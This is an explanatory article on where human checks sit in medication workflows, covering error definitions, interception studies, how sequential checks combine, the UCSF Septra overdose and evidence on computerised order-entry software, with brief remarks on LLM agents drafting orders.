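# Where human verification belongs in AI-automated medication workflows

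## The path of a medicine order and the points where it can be stopped

Medicines pass through several people and, increasingly, several computer systems before they reach patients. In a hospital, a doctor or other licensed prescriber orders the medicine, a pharmacist reviews the order, the pharmacy supplies the dose, a nurse gives it, and staff watch for its effects. Outside hospital there are fewer steps, and the patient handles the last one. A mistake can happen at any step. An adverse drug event (ADE) is harm to a patient from a medicine, whether or not a mistake caused it. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributes nearly 700,000 emergency department visits and 100,000 hospital admissions a year to ADEs.

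Each step is also a possible checkpoint, where a person or a machine can catch a mistake and stop an order or a dose before it goes further. Machines have been used alongside people at these points for decades. In the United States, automated drug cabinets arrived in the 1980s, electronic ordering and bedside barcode scanning followed in the 1990s, and a 2009 federal law then paid hospitals to adopt electronic records (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*). A newer candidate is the LLM agent. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can interpret and produce language. An LLM agent is an LLM that can also read records and take actions in other software, such as placing an order. Such an agent could in principle take part at almost any step, so it helps to know what happens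 at each one now.

### One antibiotic order in a hospital

Suppose a woman of 72 comes into hospital with pneumonia, and a doctor decides to treat her with an intravenous antibiotic.

The doctor types the order into a computerised provider order entry (CPOE) system, which sends it directly to whoever must act on it. According to *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), guidance for hospital inspectors from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a complete order includes the patient's name, age and weight; the date and time; the drug and its dose, frequency and route; the prescriber's name; and details such as duration where they apply. Most CPOE systems also include some decision support. According to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), this usually includes default doses, routes and frequencies, and better systems also give warnings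 about allergies, interactions and laboratory results. One such warning appears when a doctor orders a drug that can damage the kidneys for a patient whose creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is already high. Going ahead with an order despite a warning is called an alert override.

When doctors wrote orders on paper, a clerk at this point read the handwriting and passed the order on, a step called transcribing. Electronic ordering largely removes this step.

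A pharmacist now reviews the order before the medicine is released. CMS expects this review, called pharmacist verification, before the first dose of every medicine except in emergencies. The pharmacist considers whether the antibiotic suits the woman's condition, whether she already takes something that does the same job, and whether the dose, frequency and route are right for her. The pharmacist also checks for allergies and for interactions with her other medicines, food, laboratory tests and her other illnesses. A pharmacist who finds a problem takes it up with the doctor and records how they settled it.

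Dispensing comes next. The dose may already be on the ward, in an automated dispensing cabinet (a computer-controlled drug cupboard). In many US hospitals, as Shermock and colleagues describe, nurses can remove only medicines that a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has verified. Nurses can bypass this restriction for drugs they may need at once, such as antidotes. If the antibiotic has to go into an infusion bag, pharmacy staff usually mix it in a clean room and scan the barcodes of both the drug and the fluid against the order. Some hospitals also photograph the work or weigh the finished bag. The bag leaves the pharmacy with its own barcode.

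At the bedside, the nurse confirms the "five rights": the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time. Barcode medication administration (BCMA) automates much of this check. The nurse scans the woman's wristband and the bag, and the software matches both against the order. CMS suggests that hospitals might class antibiotics, among other medicines, as time-critical, which means giving them within thirty minutes before or after the scheduled time. The bag then runs through a pump, which in most US hospitals is a "smart" pump with a built-in library of dose limits. In some hospitals the pump also takes its settings directly from the verified order. A second nurse may repeat the check for certain high-alert medicines, which do unusual harm when something goes wrong. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises on medicines in England, counts a second check as independent only when neither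 person knows the other's result.

Once the antibiotic is running, staff follow the woman's symptoms and laboratory results, look for a reaction, and ask her how she feels. If the doctor wrote a "pharmacy to dose" order, a pharmacist sets the dose and adjusts it as results come back. Some US hospitals also use machine-learning tools to look for early signs of sepsis or kidney injury. Monitoring comes too late to stop the first dose, but it can still stop later doses in the course.

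### Errors, harms and the cases in between

A medication error is a mistake anywhere in prescribing, dispensing or giving a medicine, whether or not it harms anyone. The standard American definition, from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), is broader. *About Medication Errors* includes any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use or harm while the medicine is in the hands of a professional, a patient or a consumer, and it lists labelling, packaging, education and monitoring among the possible sources. PSNet's definition covers errors only up to the point when the patient receives the medicine.

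Some medication errors could never have caused harm. A potential adverse drug event (ADE) is an error that could have caused harm but did not, because somebody caught it or the patient was lucky. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* gives an order for amoxicillin with no route of administration as an example of an ordinary error. Most errors of that sort have little potential for harm, though some have more.

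If the doctor orders an antibiotic to which the woman with pneumonia has a serious allergy and the pharmacist stops it, the order is a medication error and a potential ADE. It is still a potential ADE if the dose reaches her and, by luck, does no harm. If she reacts, she has suffered a preventable ADE. If she had no known allergy and reacts even though everyone did their job, she has suffered an ADE without a medication error.

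Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* (Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen, 2021) found that some studies count harm from deliberate misuse as an adverse drug event (ADE) while others exclude it. It also found that some use "adverse drug event" and "adverse drug reaction" interchangeably, although an adverse drug reaction is properly a harmful response to a drug at normal doses. These differences affect any judgement about checkpoints. A checkpoint's interception rate is the share of errors reaching it that it stops, which does not measure the harm prevented. A checkpoint that stops a hundred orders with no route of administration may prevent less harm than one that stops a single allergic reaction.

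### The same medicine at home

Suppose instead that the woman is less ill and her family doctor prescribes antibiotic tablets to take at home. The doctor's software sends an electronic prescription to a community pharmacy. *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety* describes what happens next in five pharmacies. An input technician puts the printed prescription and label into a bin. A second technician takes the drug from a shelf or a dispensing robot, counts the tablets, labels the bottle and checks the count against the paperwork. The bin then goes to the pharmacist for a final check.

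The pharmacist also reviews whether the treatment is appropriate, often with less information than a hospital colleague would have. Luchen, Hall and Hough (2021) point out in *The Role of Community Pharmacists in Patient Safety* that one patient's medicines may come from several prescribers, and that a medicine that was appropriate in hospital can be mistakenly included in the plan for home. A community pharmacist may be the first person to see all of a patient's medicines together, if the pharmacy's records are complete.

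The last professional check happens when the pharmacist hands over the medicine at the counter. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority note that talking the patient through the medicine at this point can still catch an error. For example, a patient who expects an antibiotic can object if the pharmacist describes a blood-pressure tablet.

Once an outpatient collects her tablets from a community pharmacy, there is no nurse or bedside scan to check them. She reads the label herself, decides when to take the tablets, and may stop when she feels better. Nobody charts the doses. If she comes out in a rash, she has to notice it, connect it with the tablets and call someone. In a hospital, a nurse and a scanner can still catch a wrong tablet after it leaves the pharmacy, but here only the patient can, and she may never have seen the right one. Automated prescribing or dispensing for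 outpatients therefore has far fewer later checks to catch its errors.

### Is this what was ordered, and should it have been?

Two different questions lie behind the checks along this path, and the everyday word "check" covers both.

A matching question is whether this is the drug and dose ordered for this patient. A person or machine answers it by comparing the bag with the order, the wristband with the record, or the count with the label. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service similarly defines a check as cross-referencing information so that the outcome agrees with the instruction. Its guidance does not cover whether something is clinically safe.

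Judgement questions concern whether the patient should have the drug at all, at this dose or in this form. British pharmacists answer them in a review called the clinical check. *Community pharmacists' decision-making patterns in clinical prescription checking* (Elgebli, Hall and Phipps, 2025) describes a good test case built for a simulation, a prescription for amoxicillin capsules for a five-year-old. A technician who picks amoxicillin capsules, counts them correctly and puts the child's name on the bottle has matched everything on the prescription, but the prescription is still wrong because the child should have a liquid.

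British practice deliberately separates the clinical check from the accuracy check. Under the National Occupational Standards' *Undertake the final accuracy check of dispensed medicines and products*, the person doing the final accuracy check must first make sure that an appropriate person has carried out a clinical check. The CMS version of the five rights combines the two under "right dose", which requires the nurse to confirm both that the dose matches the prescription and that the prescription itself is safe. PSNet's *Pharmacist's Role in Medication Safety* (2019) notes that all five rights must be fitted to the individual patient, since age, illness and allergies change what is right.

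In the existing workflow, people do some of the matching and software helps with some of the judgement. Nurses without scanners match by eye, and an allergy warning in order-entry software answers a small part of a judgement question, provided somebody recorded the allergy. The answer to a matching question is already in the order, so the checker only has to compare. Judgement requires facts about the patient, some of which may not be in the record, and a view of which matter most.

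Matching also treats the order as correct. If the doctor orders the wrong antibiotic and nobody notices, the pharmacy will dispense it as ordered and the bedside scanner will approve it. Shermock and colleagues call pharmacist verification crucial because the later bedside scan relies on the order being correct. The scan would also miss an incorrect order placed by an LLM agent.

### Four jobs for the person

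When software does part of the work, the person still involved can have one of four jobs, which give that person very different degrees of control.

The person can make the decision. The doctor did this when choosing the woman's antibiotic, even though the software offered a default dose and might have warned about her kidneys.

A person can also approve before release, so that a proposal from someone or something else has no effect until that person accepts it. Pharmacist verification in US hospitals works like this. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals there, has resisted loosening it. Its *Medication Dispensing*, an answer to hospitals last updated in August 2023, rules out any blanket practice of letting software verify selected medicines automatically. The narrow exceptions include cases where waiting for the pharmacist could harm the patient, and cases where a practitioner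 personally controls the ordering, preparation and giving of the medicine, as can happen in an emergency department.

If an LLM agent reads the woman's record and drafts the antibiotic order for the doctor to sign, the doctor moves from deciding to approving. This change is easy to miss because the doctor's name is still on the order. Approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without checking enough.

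In the third job, orders go ahead at once and a person reviews a sample of them later. Finnish hospitals have worked in a similar way. In 2023 Shermock and colleagues described pharmacists in most of the country verifying only a limited set of orders, such as those for high-alert medicines, on weekdays and after the fact, so nurses could give a dose before any pharmacist had seen the order. US hospitals whose pharmacies close at night also use later review. Under a Joint Commission performance goal, another qualified professional reviews orders in the pharmacist's absence, and a pharmacist reviews all of them again when the pharmacy opens. Later review cannot undo a dose already given, but it can cut short a bad course of treatment and reveal a recurring fault.

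The last job is to handle only the cases that the system escalates to a clinician. The system processes the rest without human review. The clinician may be as expert as the pharmacist who verifies each order, but the system, or its rules, determines which cases the clinician sees, so a mistake that the system does not flag as doubtful never reaches a human.

A hospital can combine these jobs, for instance by having a pharmacist approve the high-alert orders and sample the others. A description of the human part of any step, from prescribing to the bedside, has to include both the person's job and the question they are answering. For example, a pharmacist who must approve every order an agent drafts can stop any order, but may be checking only whether the draft matches the doctor's note. If the note names an antibiotic the patient should not have, that pharmacist will approve it.

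## Which checkpoints catch errors, and how that is measured

In 1993, when doctors still wrote most orders by hand, researchers in Boston made the classic attempt to measure how often medication errors are intercepted. For six months, their ADE Prevention Study tracked all adults except obstetric patients on 11 units of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital. Two papers in the same issue of *JAMA* reported the results. One, led by the physician David Bates, counted harms and near-harms. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced the mistakes behind them.

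Trained nurses visited every unit at least once a day, asked staff about possible incidents and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, an interviewer from the same profession questioned each person who knew about it. The interviewers promised that answers would be confidential and would not lead to discipline. Two physicians then classified each incident independently.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) later summarised both papers in *System and equipment changes could reduce hospital medication errors*. The summary lists 247 ADEs, of which 70 were preventable, and 194 potential ADEs, of which staff stopped 83 before the patient got the drug. The 264 preventable and potential ADEs contained 334 errors because some involved mistakes at more than one step. Leape and colleagues grouped these errors by the step where each arose.

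| Step where the error arose | Errors | Intercepted | Not intercepted, no harm | Not intercepted, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
| Giving the dose | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |
| All steps | 334 | 91 (27%) | 156 | 87 |

Nurses made 86% of all interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 ordering errors caught, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists eight. Much of this difference arose because nurses inspected the clerks' transcriptions and then handled the dose itself, so mistakes from every earlier step reached them. Usually nobody checked after the nurse, which is also why staff caught only two of the 126 errors made in giving the dose.

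A checkpoint's share of catches differs from its interception rate, which depends on how many errors reached it. The Boston figures allow a rough estimate of this rate for ordering errors. If the pharmacists saw all 130 errors, they stopped 6%. If nurses had already caught 55 of them, the pharmacists saw 75 and stopped 11%. By the same reasoning, the nurses stopped between 42% and 45% of the errors that reached them. The pharmacists' rate is low partly because they often lacked the laboratory results and clinical details that would have exposed a bad order. It may also be an underestimate, because the investigators worked on the wards and could more easily miss a pharmacist's phone call to a doctor.

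### What the Boston figures count

Leape and colleagues counted each failure to catch an error as another error. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy supplied it and the nurse gave it, they recorded three errors, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. This rule attributes a larger share of errors to later steps. In their count, ordering accounts for 47% of the errors behind actual harm and giving the dose for 46%. The figures in AHRQ's summary are 56% and 34%, which fit a count that assigns each of the 70 harmful events to a single step. The rule also lowers the interception rate at the bedside, because a nurse's failure to catch an overdose is, by definition, an error that nobody intercepted there.

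Ordering errors were also the most likely to harm the patient when nobody stopped them. Of the errors that went unstopped, 41 of 67 in ordering caused harm, compared with 40 of 124 at the bedside and six of 52 in transcription and dispensing. So a checkpoint that stops bad orders probably prevents more harm than one that stops the same number of late or missed doses.

Staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong-dose errors made in ordering but only two of the 34 made at the bedside. Everyone who handles an order sheet can see a wrong dose written on it, but a nurse who draws up too much from a vial leaves much less evidence for others to notice.

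Leape and colleagues thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher than the recorded one. If a nurse queried a telephone order and the doctor corrected it before the nurse wrote it down, the error went unrecorded. The study covered two large teaching hospitals, sampled intensive care heavily and included only errors that did harm or could have. Computers handled about 12% of the faulty orders. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a hospital with electronic ordering and bedside scanning. The ranking of the steps by interception rate is more likely to carry over, since errors that arise early still pass through more people and machines.

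### Two Swedish studies with opposite answers

Chemotherapy should be a severe test of the checks, because a lethal dose is not much larger than a useful one. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* (Fyhr and Akselsson, 2012) reviewed 60 errors with injected or infused cancer drugs reported to Swedish national authorities between 1996 and 2008. Twenty-five began when a doctor prescribed the drug or transcribed the order to the pharmacy, and in all 25 the drug reached the patient. These 25 included all six errors that may have contributed to a death.

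Another 25 errors began in the pharmacy. Nurses stopped eight of those before the infusion started, and a pharmacist interrupted four more during treatment. Swedish nurses have to compare the pharmacy's label with the doctor's prescription. That comparison caught five of the eight, though it could not have caught a prescribing error. Nurses caught the other three because one infusion contained solid particles and two were the wrong colour.

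Fyhr and Akselsson consider it almost certain that Swedish staff catch prescribing errors but do not report them to the national authorities, so they warn against reading these figures as an interception rate of zero. A doctor who corrects a dose after a nurse's question has little reason to notify a regulator.

Local reports give very different results. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) analysed 775 reports that staff had filed in their own hospitals' systems, mostly in 2016. Among errors with a known outcome, 58.8% of prescribing errors never reached the patient, compared with 14.2% of errors in giving the dose.

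The agreement with the Boston pattern is weaker than it looks. Of the 315 prescribing incidents, 135 involved a prescription that was missing, incomplete or unclear. A nurse is unlikely to overlook a missing prescription. A plausible but wrong dose is much easier to miss, and if everyone misses it, it goes unreported. Nurses also wrote most of the reports, so the collection contains many doctors' errors that nurses had noticed.

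### Finding the errors that nobody noticed

The denominator of an interception rate is hard to measure. To calculate what share of errors a pharmacist stops, a researcher also has to find the ones the pharmacist let through, including those nobody noticed.

Incident reports cannot supply this number because they depend on somebody recognising an error and reporting it. The resulting rates can be very low. Sweden prepared about 350,000 injected or infused cancer treatments in 2008. If that was a typical year, the 60 cases in Fyhr and Akselsson's review come to about one per 75,000 preparations. In Boston, where investigators looked for errors every day, Leape and colleagues found about one per 2,100 doses. The studies also differ in the drugs they covered and how they defined errors, so the 36-fold difference in rates does not show that Swedish chemotherapy was that much safer than ordinary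 care in Boston.

Error reports also leave out some causes. In an interview with PSNet, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thought this figure was probably too low. When a doctor ignores a warning after seeing 57 others that day, the person filing the report may not blame the software.

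Chart review finds more errors because a reviewer reads records whether or not anyone has complained. It works best for ordering errors, since the order stays on file and the reviewer can compare it with the patient's weight, allergies and laboratory results. It is poor at detecting bedside errors, because if a nurse gives the wrong tablet but charts the right one, the record shows no error. Researchers often combine methods for this reason. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) used pharmacists' own reports, a nurse's review of every chart and a review of every medication sheet.

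In direct observation, a researcher watches nurses prepare and give medicines, records what each patient receives and compares it with the orders. This catches missed doses and wrong infusion rates that staff did not notice, so the measured error rates are usually much higher than those from incident reports. Direct observation is expensive, and nurses may take more care when somebody is watching. Like any check against the orders, it also misses errors in the orders themselves.

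The choice of method depends on the checkpoint. Chart review can measure pharmacist verification if the system keeps the original version of each order. Reviewers judge every order as it arrived, without knowing what the pharmacist decided, and then see which of the bad orders the pharmacist stopped. For a bedside check, an observer has to inspect the dose before the nurse does and then watch whether the nurse catches any error. Researchers can also plant errors in a simulation, so that they know exactly how many there were to catch, but the people being tested may suspect that something is wrong. Incident reports can still show how a particular error got through, which the other methods may not reveal.

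### How several checks combine

With interception rates in hand, a hospital can estimate how many errors get past a series of checks:

errors reaching patients = orders × error rate × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Each r is the interception rate of one check. In an invented example, doctors place 10,000 orders, and 500 of them are wrong. Warning software catches 50% of the errors that reach it, pharmacists catch 50% and nurses catch 30%. The software therefore lets 250 errors through, the pharmacists 125 and the nurses 87.5. Together the three checks stop 82.5% of the errors, although none alone stops more than half.

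The calculation is sound if each rate describes the errors that reach that check. Instead, studies often measure how well a check performs on errors in general. The two rates are the same only if the checks are independent, meaning that an error the software misses is no harder for the pharmacist to catch than any other error.

Suppose instead that half of the 500 errors are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the patient's weight is recorded incorrectly. The software catches the other 250, so the pharmacists and nurses receive only errors they cannot see, and all 250 of these reach patients. A researcher who tested the pharmacists and nurses separately on all 500 original errors could still find that pharmacists caught 50% and nurses caught 30%. The prediction of 87.5 would be too low by a factor of almost three, even though every measured rate was accurate.

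Real checks probably fall between these extremes. For example, if half the errors are easy to catch and half are hard, the software, pharmacists and nurses might catch 80%, 80% and 50% of the easy ones, and 20%, 20% and 10% of the hard ones. The averages would still be 50%, 50% and 30%.

| | Left after software | Left after pharmacists | Left after nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 250 | 125 | 87.5 |
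| Some errors hard for all three | 250 | 170 | 149 |
| Half the errors invisible to all three | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In the middle case, the pharmacists are as skilled as before but stop only 32% of the errors that reach them, because the software has already caught most of the easy ones. The same would happen to a pharmacist working behind a good AI reviewer, and a manager who looked only at the number of catches might decide that the pharmacist was no longer needed.

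Checks can also complement each other. If the pharmacists caught exactly the half of the errors that the software misses, none would reach the nurses. A second check that catches a modest share of errors but uses different information can therefore be more useful than one that closely duplicates the first.

One of the Boston hospitals had an example of dependent checks in its paper records. As many as six people might record a patient's allergies, in different parts of the record. Pharmacists had to check for allergies each time they dispensed, but the pharmacy knew only about those noted in the orders. Ward staff were supposed to write them at the top of every order page but rarely did. The pharmacist's check therefore often relied on the ward having done its part, even though the steps would look like separate defences on an organisation chart. Leape and colleagues report that about a third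 of the erroneous orders got through the rest of the system.

The formula also covers only errors that start with the order. Later mistakes go through fewer checks, so they need a separate calculation. If nurses make an error in 1% of 10,000 doses and colleagues intercept 2% of those errors, the rate found in Boston, 98 errors reach patients. This is more than the 87.5 ordering errors that reach patients, even though the ordering error rate is five times as high.

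### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, staff at UCSF gave a 16-year-old boy 38.5 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one, after the mistaken order passed every check. He had a seizure some hours later and recovered. The hospital had computerised the whole medication process, and Wachter, who worked there, told UCSF (2015) that the error happened in a "completely wired environment". He made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor*. A single case can't be used to estimate error rates, but this one is unusually well documented at each step.

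According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), the prescriber, a resident (a doctor in training), originally ordered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The pharmacist asked for the dose to be changed to 160 mg, or one tablet. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software had kept the unit from the earlier entry, so the order now called for 160 mg per kilogram. For a boy of 38.5 kg, that is 6,160 mg, or 38.5 tablets.

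The UCSF software did produce warnings, but the resident confirmed the order. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that clinicians often overrode warnings because there were so many, often about trivial matters, and the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor ones. PSNet describes a study in which antibiotic overdoses also reached patients after prescribers overrode alerts.

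The order next went to the pharmacist. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist* explains that a pharmacist had to sign off on every medication order on the children's service. The pharmacist had asked for 160, and the order showed 160. In Wachter's account, the staff saw what they expected to see. This check was weak because the pharmacist, however diligent, already had the answer in mind and was looking for confirmation that the resident had entered it.

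A robot then packed the tablets accurately, with no way to judge whether the dose made sense. A pharmacist quoted on technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type, said that technicians only sorted the robot's packages by location, and that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check them because the robot was so accurate. Carr argues that a person packing the dose would almost certainly have noticed the error. This is plausible, since few people would count out 38 tablets for one dose without wondering why, but nobody can test it.

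At the bedside, the nurse thought the dose seemed large. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that the nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months, considered asking the head nurse but decided against it because the head nurse was busy. The barcode scan of the first tablet showed an intended dose of 39 tablets, rounded up from 38½. The scan was correct in that the tablets matched the order. The nurse wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

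Other circumstances made the dose easier to accept. Salber notes that the nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward, and that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before his procedure. He was therefore less likely to suspect an error, and a patient's suspicion is often the last defence.

Wachter describes failures like this with the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. As KevinMD (2012) summarises it, harm comes mostly from gaps in an organisation's layers of protection, which let ordinary human mistakes through. At UCSF the gaps lined up because the layers relied on the same electronic order. The robot and the scanner both took the dose from it, so neither could have found the dose wrong. The pharmacist read the order expecting the number it contained. A check that calculated the dose from the boy's weight and the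 usual range for Septra, and could block the order, would have used different information.

The nurse also had different information, namely a half-full cup of tablets and some idea of what a normal dose looks like. That check raised a doubt, which the scan then helped to settle the wrong way. In the formula, an extra check can at worst have no effect, but here the scan's correct result on the matching question seems to have made the nurse less likely to act on a judgement question. Without the scan, the nurse might have gone to find the head nurse, or might have given the tablets anyway.

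## Prescribing: what order-entry software catches and what it adds

Computerised order entry (CPOE) software is the first checkpoint for a medicine order. Its form limits what the doctor can enter, and a set of rules then compares the entry with the patient's record.

The order form has doctors choose the drug, strength and route from lists, so nobody has to read their handwriting, and the software can reject an order that lacks a dose or a route. The software's rules also need information about the patient. An allergy rule compares the new drug with the patient's recorded allergies, and an interaction rule compares it with the patient's other drugs. A dose rule compares the amount with a limit. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* (Kazemi, Fors and colleagues, 2010) describes a fairly complete dose rule from a neonatal ward in Iran. It calculated the normal range from the baby's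 diagnosis, age, weight, gestational age and kidney function. If an order fell outside that range, the doctor saw a suggested dose and the reason for it.

Most US hospitals buy such rules from a company that maintains a drug database, and choose which warnings to show. The rules also depend on what staff have recorded. For example, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the databases can flag drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the record, and without it no warning appears.

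### Fewer errors, with a less certain effect on harm

The best-known evidence for CPOE also comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital. Bates and colleagues' *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) compared six medical and surgical units there before and after doctors began ordering by computer. Serious errors reaching patients fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days.

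That total combines preventable adverse drug events (ADEs) with potential ADEs that nobody intercepted. The potential ADEs fell by 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98 per 1,000 patient-days, while preventable ADEs fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, which could easily be chance. Errors that hurt nobody therefore account for 86% of the improvement. The study did not demonstrate a reduction in harm, but it was too small to rule out a worthwhile one. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled hospital studies and did find fewer preventable ADEs, as well as fewer errors, with computer ordering than with paper. Most of those studies also compared one period with another, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed.

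*Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* reports that serious errors per admission fell by 44% in wards that introduced the software, with no significant change in comparison wards. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders. Reviewers found 81 serious procedural errors in 1,053 admissions before the change and three in 629 afterwards. Serious clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, fell from 0.17 to 0.13 per admission, but this could be due to chance. The software's order form therefore seems to have worked well against procedural errors, but the evidence that its rules prevent clinical errors is weak.

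Even the order-entry form helps only if it requires prescribers to enter the details. Cho, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, examined 534 computer orders for high-risk drugs in a Korean hospital and found 360 errors in 286 of them. Of these errors, 337 were omissions, usually of the route. Nurses dealt correctly with 339 of the 360 errors by following the unit's written protocol. They did worse with the 13 orders that gave an ambiguous dose, eight of which ended in an overdose of furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water.

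In the Iranian ward, by contrast, Kazemi and colleagues counted only wrong doses and wrong intervals, which look like normal orders. In the first two months of the study, staff caught just 12 of the 313 errors that the software's warnings had not stopped. CPOE is therefore most dependable against the errors that nurses would probably have caught without it.

### Dangerous orders that pass without a warning

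US hospitals can test their software with a simulation run by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation of large employers that pay for health care. Hospital staff enter made-up patients into the live record system. A clinician then orders medicines that would harm those patients and records every response from the software. Almost all the orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. Leapfrog also includes harmless orders, and disqualifies hospitals whose software warns about too many of them.

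*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals on a test of whether their software warns about dangerous orders. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so about a third of the dangerous orders still produced no warning. Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses, reached 85.6%, while checks that need more of the patient's record, such as laboratory results or diagnoses, reached 46.1%. Hospitals chose whether to take the test, and the researchers suspect that those that didn't would have scored lower.

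These scores are also an upper limit on the share of errors the software would stop, because a hospital gets full credit when a warning appears, whether or not a doctor would act on it.

Co and colleagues studied how much of the gap comes from hospitals' own settings. They ran the test on one company's drug database with every warning switched on, then compared its score with those of hospitals that used the same database in 2018. All these scores leave out the checks on laboratory results and drug levels, which the company could not test.

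| Type of check | Database with all warnings on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Conflict with a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |
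| Orders that could kill | 100% | 81.2% |

The last row is the most worrying because nearly one in five potentially fatal orders got no response, although the database contained a rule for every one. Many hospitals have evidently raised the severity at which an interaction warning appears, loosened the dose limits, or turned off whole classes of duplicate warnings.

Two of the five authors work for the database's vendor, which benefits if hospitals' settings get the blame. But later results also suggest that the settings are at fault. In 2024, scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16, even though all the hospitals within each group used the same record system and database.

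Under the standard in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), doctors must enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer, and the software must warn about at least 60% of the test errors. A hospital can therefore pass even if its software misses four in ten of the dangerous test orders. The share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to the news site TechTarget.

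### Errors that come from the software

Between 2002 and 2004 the sociologist Ross Koppel led a study of how junior doctors used CPOE at a large teaching hospital. The researchers interviewed staff, watched them work and surveyed 261 of the doctors. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay et al., 2005) describes 22 ways the system made errors more likely.

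One involved doses. The order screen listed the unit sizes the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought it in 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors mistook that for the usual dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the screen to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

Changing a dose could also cause errors, because doctors had to order the new dose and cancel the old one separately. If they did only the first, both orders stayed active and the patient could get both doses. The mistake was hard to spot because one patient's medicines could fill 20 screens. About half the doctors reported that this had delayed cancellations by several hours.

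Antibiotics needed fresh approval after three days, but when the hospital moved ordering to a computer, it left the reminder as a sticker on the patient's paper chart. Doctors ordering from the electronic chart missed the sticker, though the software was not at fault in the narrow sense. In the survey, 83% had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotic treatment.

Koppel and colleagues measured what doctors reported and did not count errors or injuries. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) also objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital in the study had since stopped using it. Some of the specific screens are surely gone, but the kinds of error have been more persistent. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, lists wrong doses, duplicate orders, and orders that never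 reached their intended destination among the most frequent.

Two studies of children's hospitals reported opposite changes in deaths after the hospitals introduced CPOE. In 2005 Han and colleagues reported that deaths rose among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital, while in 2010 Longhurst and colleagues reported that deaths fell across a Stanford children's hospital. The way each hospital introduced the software probably explains much of the difference. In Pittsburgh, staff could no longer enter orders before a critically ill child arrived, which left them less time to prepare drugs. The hospital also moved urgent drugs from the intensive care unit to the central pharmacy at around the same time. Neither study had a control group, and they followed different patients, so neither reliably estimates CPOE's effect on mortality elsewhere.

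### Orders for the wrong patient

Order-entry software makes it easier to enter an order in the wrong patient's record, because another record is a click away, whereas a doctor using paper writes in one patient's chart. The misplaced order can look sensible, and later matching checks will not catch it because they treat the order as correct.

Researchers find wrong-patient orders by searching the software's activity logs for retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for someone else within the next ten. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) applied a version with a longer cancellation window to a year of orders at a large US health system. They found 5,764 apparent wrong-patient events among 5.46 million medication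 orders, or about one in 950. Quick dose corrections were more common, at 20,153.

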